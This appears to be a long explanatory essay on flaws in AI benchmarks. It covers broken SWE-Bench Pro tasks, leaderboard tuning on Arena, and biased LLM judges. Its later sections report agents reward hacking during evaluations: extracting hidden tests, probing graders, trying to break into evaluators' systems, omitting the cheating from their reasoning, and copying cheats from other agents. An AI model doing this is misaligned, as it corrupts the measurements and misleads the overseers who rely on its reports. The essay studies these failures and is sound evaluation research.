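Scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Part of that rise comes from a change in test conditions. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score at a medium reasoning setting, with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task. At the high setting, it scored 25.9% within those limits and 41.8% with looser ones. The 80.3% is Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5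 and Mythos 5*. Measured from 41.8%, the rise is about 38 points instead of 57. Fable 5 isn't on the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, where the top score is 61.5%.

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed:

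- AI agents with access to the code ran the tests and investigated the failures, repeating this several times for each task. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis. They classed 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%.

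OpenAI put the share at about 30%. The engineers and the agents overlapped on the type of fault in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often saw several faults in one task. Neither review looked for faults in the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

Some of the faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro without naming a replacement, and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

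Neither Scale AI nor the SWE-bench authors seem to have published a detailed reply to the audits, but both groups had already acknowledged some of the problems. The SWE-bench authors worked with OpenAI on Verified because the original tests were rejecting good code. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a correct solution may fail a task's original tests. One of the Pro authors also said on the forum Hacker News that choosing copyleft code was only "a best attempt at decontamination", and that the private startup code was the real safeguard.

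### Which way the errors push the score

| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (narrow) tests | Working code fails over an unnecessary detail | Too low |
| Missing requirements (wide tests) | Code does what the description asks but fails hidden demands | Too low |
| Misleading description | A model that follows the instructions fails | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete code passes | Too high |
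| Leaked answers | A model passes from memory | Usually too high |

The two reviews of Pro differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers' results therefore suggest considerably more undeserved passes.

Leaks don't always make a score too high, because they can offset a test that is too strict. Suppose a model can write the feature in the Django task but would normally fail because it would give the parameter a different name from the one the test requires. If the leak reveals that name, the model passes, and the result happens to describe its ability correctly.

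Models do pass broken tasks. Fable 5 scored 80.3% on Pro, which is about 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Low-coverage tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if Fable 5 passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other faults, or at least 26 by the agents' lower counts. It may have guessed the hidden details from the style of the surrounding code or already known them, but the score doesn't show which.

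Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated both kinds of error in Pro's grader. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random tasks and used an AI judge to decide whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. The sample is small, the judge can make mistakes, and Datacurve benefits if Pro looks bad, but the figures are useful for estimating how such errors affect a score.

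Let t be the share of tasks that a model truly solves. Its expected score is then

score = 0.76 × t + 0.085 × (1 − t) = 0.085 + 0.675 × t.

A model that truly solves 10% of the tasks would score about 15%, one that solves 26% would score 26%, and one that solves 80% would score 62.5%. The grader's errors therefore make scores too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. They also understate progress, since a real gain of 10 points raises the score by less than 7.

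By this formula, even a perfect model would score only 76%, which is less than Fable 5 scored. Either Datacurve's small sample overstated the errors or the error rates differ between models, as they would if some models had learned more of the hidden details than others. Differing rates make gains very hard to interpret. Suppose two models each truly solve 60% of the tasks. With Datacurve's rates, the older one scores 49%. If the newer one has learned enough hidden names that the tests reject only 10% of its correct patches, it scores 57.4%, a rise of 8.4 points with no real gain. If the error rates had stayed the same, an equal rise would have reflected a real gain of 12.4 points.

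### What maintainers think of patches that pass

Another way to check a grader is to have people review the same code. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one got the core function wrong. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing patch, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the original programmers had taken to do the tasks from scratch.

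That sample was tiny, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three projects in Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI, and asked them not to reject a patch for lacking tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes without being told what they were. They accepted only 68%, although all 47 had been good enough to merge at the time. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the share of tasks with a patch that maintainers would merge was still, on average, 24 percentage points lower than the test score. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the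 patches that passed the tests.

Only some of these rejections show that the tests were wrong. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and the grader was wrong to pass these if the benchmark is meant to measure bug fixing. They rejected others for wordy code or ignoring the project's conventions, which SWE-bench never set out to test. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can normally revise a pull request after criticism. METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems with code quality.

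METR also showed the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. That rate is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. METR's patches were not a random sample either, and one task in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

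It is much less clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' merge rates is growing. Across the five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). When METR left out GPT-5, which had not been the top scorer at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1).

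## Tuning for public leaderboards and automated judges

Evaluators can run a program to see whether it works, but they have no such check for a letter, a summary or a piece of advice. Many benchmarks therefore use people or a language model to choose the better of two answers. Both kinds of judge respond to style as well as content, so a developer can raise a model's score by training it to write in the style the judges prefer.

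### How votes become ratings

The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now just Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that sports statisticians also use. It gives each competitor a positive strength, π, and assumes that

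P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

The software calculates the model strengths that would have made the actual votes most probable. Unlike a simple win rate, this method gives more credit for beating strong opponents. It can also rank two models that were never compared directly, by using their results against shared opponents.

Arena publishes the strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. If R is the rating,

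P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400)).

At the end of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the main chat leaderboard with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1507, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家. With a 20-point lead, voters would choose the leader's answer over the fifth-placed model's only about 53% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.05))).

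### The value of private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million votes and 243 models on Chatbot Arena. Most of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some companies tested many unreleased variants anonymously and published only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 such variants on the site, Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none.

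Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, as with the ten equal attempts described earlier. To demonstrate this on the real leaderboard, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the error.

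Singh and colleagues put the simulated benefit at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that the spread of the simulated scores was arbitrary, and estimated the real benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Luck alone could plausibly produce LMArena's figure of 11 points. Gemini 4 Carbon's margin of error was ±10 points after 4,255 votes, which implies about ±12 after 3,000, or a standard deviation of 6. The best of 50 equally good variants would then score about 14 points too high, and the best of 27 about 12. An 11-point lead raises the chance of winning a vote only from 50% to 51.6%, but in the November 2026 rankings it separated third place from tenth.

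Variants can also differ in quality. When the researchers submitted two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release, one scored 1097 and the other 1059. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help a company find its better version, and that any excess score due to luck disappears as new votes arrive. This is a reasonable defence of testing variants, but it doesn't justify hiding the other scores or help a competitor that submits only one model because it doesn't know it may submit more. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that every company could submit as many variants as the site had room for.

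### Training on voters' questions

Companies whose models appear more often on the site also collect more of its users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Past questions are useful because people repeat them. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

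To find out how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
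|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled and the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard itself. ArenaHard and leaderboard rankings of existing models have a correlation of 98.6%, but this may not hold for a model trained on Arena data.

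The MMLU result is also only weak evidence that the gain was hollow. A multiple-choice test can't measure how clear an explanation is or how useful advice is, so the models may really have improved at answering the sorts of question Arena's visitors ask. Human ratings of the three copies on other kinds of question would help settle this.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The 27 variants preceded Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta's launch statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But Meta had released a different version for download, and users soon noticed that it gave plainer answers.

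LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site then tested the released version, which came 32nd, according to a post quoted in TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

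Meta responded that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

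The released model was more capable than 32nd place might suggest. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists it as 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time on an index that combines many benchmarks. Tuning for voters had mainly changed how the answers read, which was apparently enough to move a model up about thirty places.

### Changed rules and a growing business

Since September 2025, if a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena has marked its score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*). A company can still publish a score shortly before release, but it must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

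Singh and colleagues asked for a limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and for publication of every score. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* included neither as of October 2026. Companies may test multiple variants if the system has room, and Arena sends them the results privately. Arena also shares conversations with them to help them improve their models.

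Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped receiving votes, although the official list named only 47. Retiring models affects the ratings because visitors' questions change over time. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model retired early keeps a rating based mostly on questions in English. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through such a shift also changed the ranking of the other three. Arena gives more weight to votes on models that appear less often, but this can't make up for the votes a model no longer receives after it is retired.

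None of this has reduced the leaderboard's influence. AI companies routinely cite its rankings when they launch models. By June 2026, Arena was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena has a conflict of interest because it depends financially on some of the companies it ranks, though there is no evidence that payments affect the ratings.

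### Language models as judges

Collecting human votes takes time, so many benchmarks use a language model to choose between answers. Arena introduced an automated ranking in July 2026, based on models trained on its users' past votes (Arena's *Product Changelog*).

A judge model receives the question, the answers and some instructions, and returns a score or a preference. To assess an answer properly, it may have to solve the problem itself or check unfamiliar facts. Length, headings and a confident tone are much easier to detect, and a judge that relies on them will usually be right until developers train a model to score well with it.

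*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested an extreme case, a "null model" that ignores the question and always returns the same text, written to mislead the judge. It achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark at the time, and scored 9.55 out of 10 on another, MT-Bench. The experiment shows that a model could get a high score from those judges without answering the question. It doesn't show that published scores were false, since no company had submitted such a model.

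The 86.5% was a "length-controlled" win rate, which means that the benchmark had already corrected for length. One way to make such a correction is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + c × (length_A − length_B)

Here s is the logarithm of a model's strength, and the software estimates both c and the strengths from the data. The leaderboard then ranks models by s alone. In an invented example, A wins 60% of its contests with B, a log-odds of 0.41. If A's longer answers account for 0.20 of that, the remaining 0.21 corresponds to a win rate of 55%.

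The correction covers only the features that evaluators have thought of and can measure. In 2026 Arena found that a new way of collecting votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the correction for each bias. A developer can still gain from any bias that has no term yet, as happened with the null model.

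A correction can also remove too much. Some questions need a long answer, and if better models tend to give more detail, the formula may count part of their advantage as length bias. The right size for the correction also varies. In August 2025, Arena stopped correcting for style by default on its web search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there.

Newer judges have not solved the problem. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade the work of 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically (correlation 0.99), but agreed less on scores for individual answers (0.72). They also tended to agree less about the answers of models with higher average scores (correlation −0.51 across the 32 models).

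Part of that decline may be statistical, because correlations shrink when the answers differ less. The near-perfect agreement on rankings is also less impressive than it looks, because the models ranged from untuned ones that sometimes wrote incoherent text to much stronger reasoning models, which makes them far easier to rank than the top ten on a leaderboard.

Judges that agree may all have missed the same problem. One task asked for a pitch to investors in a Chinese education company, and a model proposed for-profit after-school tutoring, which China had banned in 2021. None of the three judges noticed the ban, and Claude gave the pitch 9.3 out of 10 while Gemini gave it 9.9. Song and colleagues then told the judges to write down relevant knowledge and their own likely biases before grading. Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

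In tests on two models' answers, this procedure reduced agreement between the judges by 21% to 34%. The researchers concluded that much of the original agreement came from a shared preference for polished writing. The pitch supports that conclusion, but the study had no human ratings, so it can't show which set of scores was more accurate overall. The judges also wrote their own grading criteria under the new procedure, and differences in criteria would lower agreement on their own. When the researchers gave them the same five headings, most of the agreement returned.

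### When style is what users want

Defenders of preference votes can reply that style is part of quality. People want answers that are clear, friendly and well laid out, and a model that learns to write them has improved. LMArena said that any sizeable rise in an Arena score must come from substantial improvements to the model. If the score is meant to measure how well a model pleases people comparing two answers, a gain from tuning for votes is largely real. It counts as fitting the grader only when readers take the score as a measure of something else, such as reasoning or knowledge.

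This defence works for a model that people can use, but not for the Llama 4 score, because the version voters liked was not the one Meta released for download. It is also weaker when voters can't see faults they would care about. People often don't know the answer to the question they ask, so they may prefer a confident error to a cautious reply. In July 2026 Arena added a ranking that gives factual accuracy a 25% weight, based on checks of more than 2 million claims in models' answers. Users have to switch it on, and the default ranking still depends on preference (Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026)).

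Preference votes can also hide progress. In IT之家's November figures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 1502 points on the chat leaderboard, one point below Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined it in February. On Arena's web design leaderboard, where voters compare working pages, Fable 5.2 was first and Opus 4.6 was not in the top ten. Most chat questions may be too easy to need the newer model's extra ability, or voters may not recognise it in a written answer.

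## Agents that exploit the test environment

A chatbot can influence its score only through the answer it writes. An agent can also open files, run programs and often go online, so it may be able to access the grader or even the answers. While looking for a way to pass, it can come across weaknesses that the test's designers missed.

A programming test can become less valid as models improve, even if nobody leaks it or tunes a model to it, because models that program better are better at finding loopholes in the test environment. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that leading models exploit benchmarks spontaneously, without overfitting. They sorted past incidents into eight recurring kinds of flaw and built a tool that uses coding agents to look for such flaws in benchmarks.

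Evaluators have caught models searching the web for published solutions, looking for the scoring program and writing code that just returns the values a test expects. They call this cheating or reward hacking, though neither term necessarily implies an intent to deceive. Whether a web search counts as cheating depends on the task, since programmers routinely look things up. NIST considers it cheating to use information that the test's designers did not intend the model to have and that nobody would have in the real situation the test imitates.

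The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI models tried to hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to get the solution to a benchmark. The attempt became known in July 2026.

### METR's time horizon

One of the most cited measures of AI progress, METR's time horizon, shows how much a result can depend on the treatment of cheating. METR has a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do many of them. The typical time they need serves as the measure of a task's difficulty. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, t. The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of t, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and one way to write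 it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k).

Here k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which the formula gives ½. For example, if h were 2 hours and k were 1, the agent would succeed on 67% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 33% at four-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent with that horizon may not be able to do every two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that the tasks are self-contained and that a program can grade them, unlike much office work. The professionals also had no background knowledge of each project, so their times are closer to those of a new employee than of an experienced one.

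Success is uneven even on tasks near a model's time horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, used 170 tasks and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023.

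### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard agent program. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures. This time it also calculated the horizon in two other ways:

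| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from a decision about scoring. At a doubling time of 131 days, that difference corresponds to about 20 months of progress.

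METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. All of them depend on which attempts METR detected and how it treated them. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. Even the 11.3-hour figure could be too high or too low by a factor of two or three.

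METR still concluded, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. That is plausible, but OpenAI supplied the scores and had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

A hypothetical example shows why the three rules give such different answers. An agent attempts 40 tasks. It solves 12 honestly, passes 12 by cheating and fails 16.

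| Treatment of cheating | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 12 / 40 | 30% |
| Discard the attempts | 12 / 28 | 43% |
| Count as success | 24 / 40 | 60% |

The share of the 40 tasks that the agent could have solved honestly is between 30%, if it could have solved none of the 12 on which it cheated, and 60%, if it could have solved all of them. Counting cheating as failure is cautious for a leaderboard, but it may understate what the model can do, so it can be risky when an evaluator wants to know whether the model is dangerous.

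Discarding the attempts gives the right answer only if the agent would have solved the same share of the 12 tasks as of the other 28. The 12 are likely to be harder, because an agent has more reason to cheat on a task it can't solve.

Suppose that 20 of the 40 tasks are easy and 20 are hard:

| | Solved honestly | Passed by cheating | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Hard tasks | 1 | 11 | 8 |

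Discarding the tasks on which the agent cheated leaves 19 easy tasks and 9 hard ones, so the agent has in effect taken an easier test. It solved 11 of these easy tasks and 1 of the hard ones. If it had solved the one easy and 11 hard tasks discarded at the same rates, it would have gained another 11/19 + 11 × 1/9, or about 1.8 tasks. Its total would then be 13.8 out of 40, or 34.5%, well below the 43% that discarding gives. Even 34.5% is too high if the agent cheated on the hardest of the hard tasks.

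The time horizon is especially sensitive to this, because a strong model's result depends mainly on the longest tasks and METR has few of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the collection it used for GPT-5.6 Sol take people an estimated eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those, and the other 26 times are estimates.

Signs of this ceiling appeared before the cheating did. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

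Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month away from their jobs to do it. METR nevertheless extended its collection in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For the longer tasks, METR again relied on estimates of how long people would need.

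Repairing the tasks also changes the results. When METR enlarged its original collection, it removed 15 tasks and rewrote the definitions of 40 others, generally because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. GPT-5's horizon then rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. METR's figures don't show how much of that rise came from repairs and how much from new tasks or chance.

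### How often models try to cheat

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating more systematically in July 2026. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Hacking is therefore part of the task, but each task has rules and a defined scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating when it leaves that scope or breaks the rules.

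AISI used a language model as a monitor, which read the full record of each attempt and flagged any cheating. All five models in the study tried to cheat in some attempts, though nobody had prompted them to:

| Model | Attempts with detected cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Agents that exploited the tests commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target or probed the evaluation software for the answer. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

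The percentages are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases. They also include failed attempts to cheat, so they don't measure how much cheating would have raised a score. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides some independent support for using this kind of monitor. It compared several ways of detecting cheating on programming problems and found a language-model judge highly effective in clear cases.

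AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and inferred that training methods matter a great deal. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out a trend. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 17% if the attempts are independent. If the other models had similar numbers of attempts, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. Cheating would still be a problem if its rate stayed constant, since a more capable model may succeed more often when it tries to cheat, or cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

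When asked what they had done, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. In 87% of its cheating cases, Claude Opus 4.7 had written no reasoning about the action, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases, The Decoder reports. Some training methods can make this worse by teaching models to leave shortcuts out of their reasoning.

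AISI says that its staff manually review the records behind the capability results it publishes and that, to the best of their knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in any of those results. Published scores can therefore be valid even when models often try to cheat. However, reviewers can catch only the cheating they recognise, and evaluators may not have time for manual review before a release.

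### Why published cheating rates differ so much

Newer models can cheat much less often than those in AISI's study, at least in some tests. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, published cheating rates from 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At the other extreme, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

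The difference between these figures and AISI's doesn't measure progress, because the two organisations used different tasks, and a cheating rate depends heavily on how many opportunities to cheat a task offers. On CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11%, nearly three times Gray Swan's figure for the same model. The next-best model on CheatBench was at 39%, and Grok was at 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Both tests show very large differences between models under the same conditions, which is good evidence that developers can reduce cheating.

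Even a 0.8% cheating rate may be too high for an agent that works all day. If an agent had 100 similar opportunities to cheat, each with an independent 0.8% risk, the chance that it would cheat at least once would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Gray Swan therefore recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most of these rates describe agents working alone, but developers increasingly use teams of agents that can read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on whether cheating spreads in such teams. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong value, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to suit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't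 complete the task as specified.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model related to Sol. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats only partly discouraged other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating submissions, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that the record also shows them how to cheat, because the cheat is the only code they can see that passes the faulty test. The label clearly matters, since agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record called it accepted. The second explanation better fits the copying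 of rejected cheats.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

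The effect varied greatly between models. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Anthropic model or every task. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

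How often a model exploits the test environment when working alone may be a poor predictor of how often it does so when working with other agents. Agents that copy one another also don't give independent results, so a hundred passes may all come from one agent's discovery of an exploit.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. It is much less certain how strongly cheating spreads in ordinary use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which agents picked up exploits from a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may not have been the main reason they cheated.

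### Could unclear instructions be to blame?

A model that uses an unintended method may have misunderstood what the evaluator would allow. OpenAI lists "interpreting user instructions too permissively" as one cause of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model tends to assume that it may do anything the user has not explicitly forbidden. Security tests are especially easy to misunderstand, because the model has to break into one system and leave the next one alone.

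The wording of a prompt affects how often models cheat. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios and found that small changes to the prompt made a large difference. METR believes that prompts and task instructions influence the rates it observes. In one of Vaid's experiments, one added sentence told lone agents that a submission counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of these 68 agents, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

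But unclear instructions can't explain all of the cheating. Every agent in Vaid's experiments, including those 30, had instructions that expressly forbade the cheat. When Vaid added a note to the record in another experiment, acknowledging that the test was faulty, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated fell from 86% to 44%, but the share for GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 95% to 81%. AISI saw models consider in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models disavowed cheating strategies when asked about them, which suggests that they could tell what users wanted.

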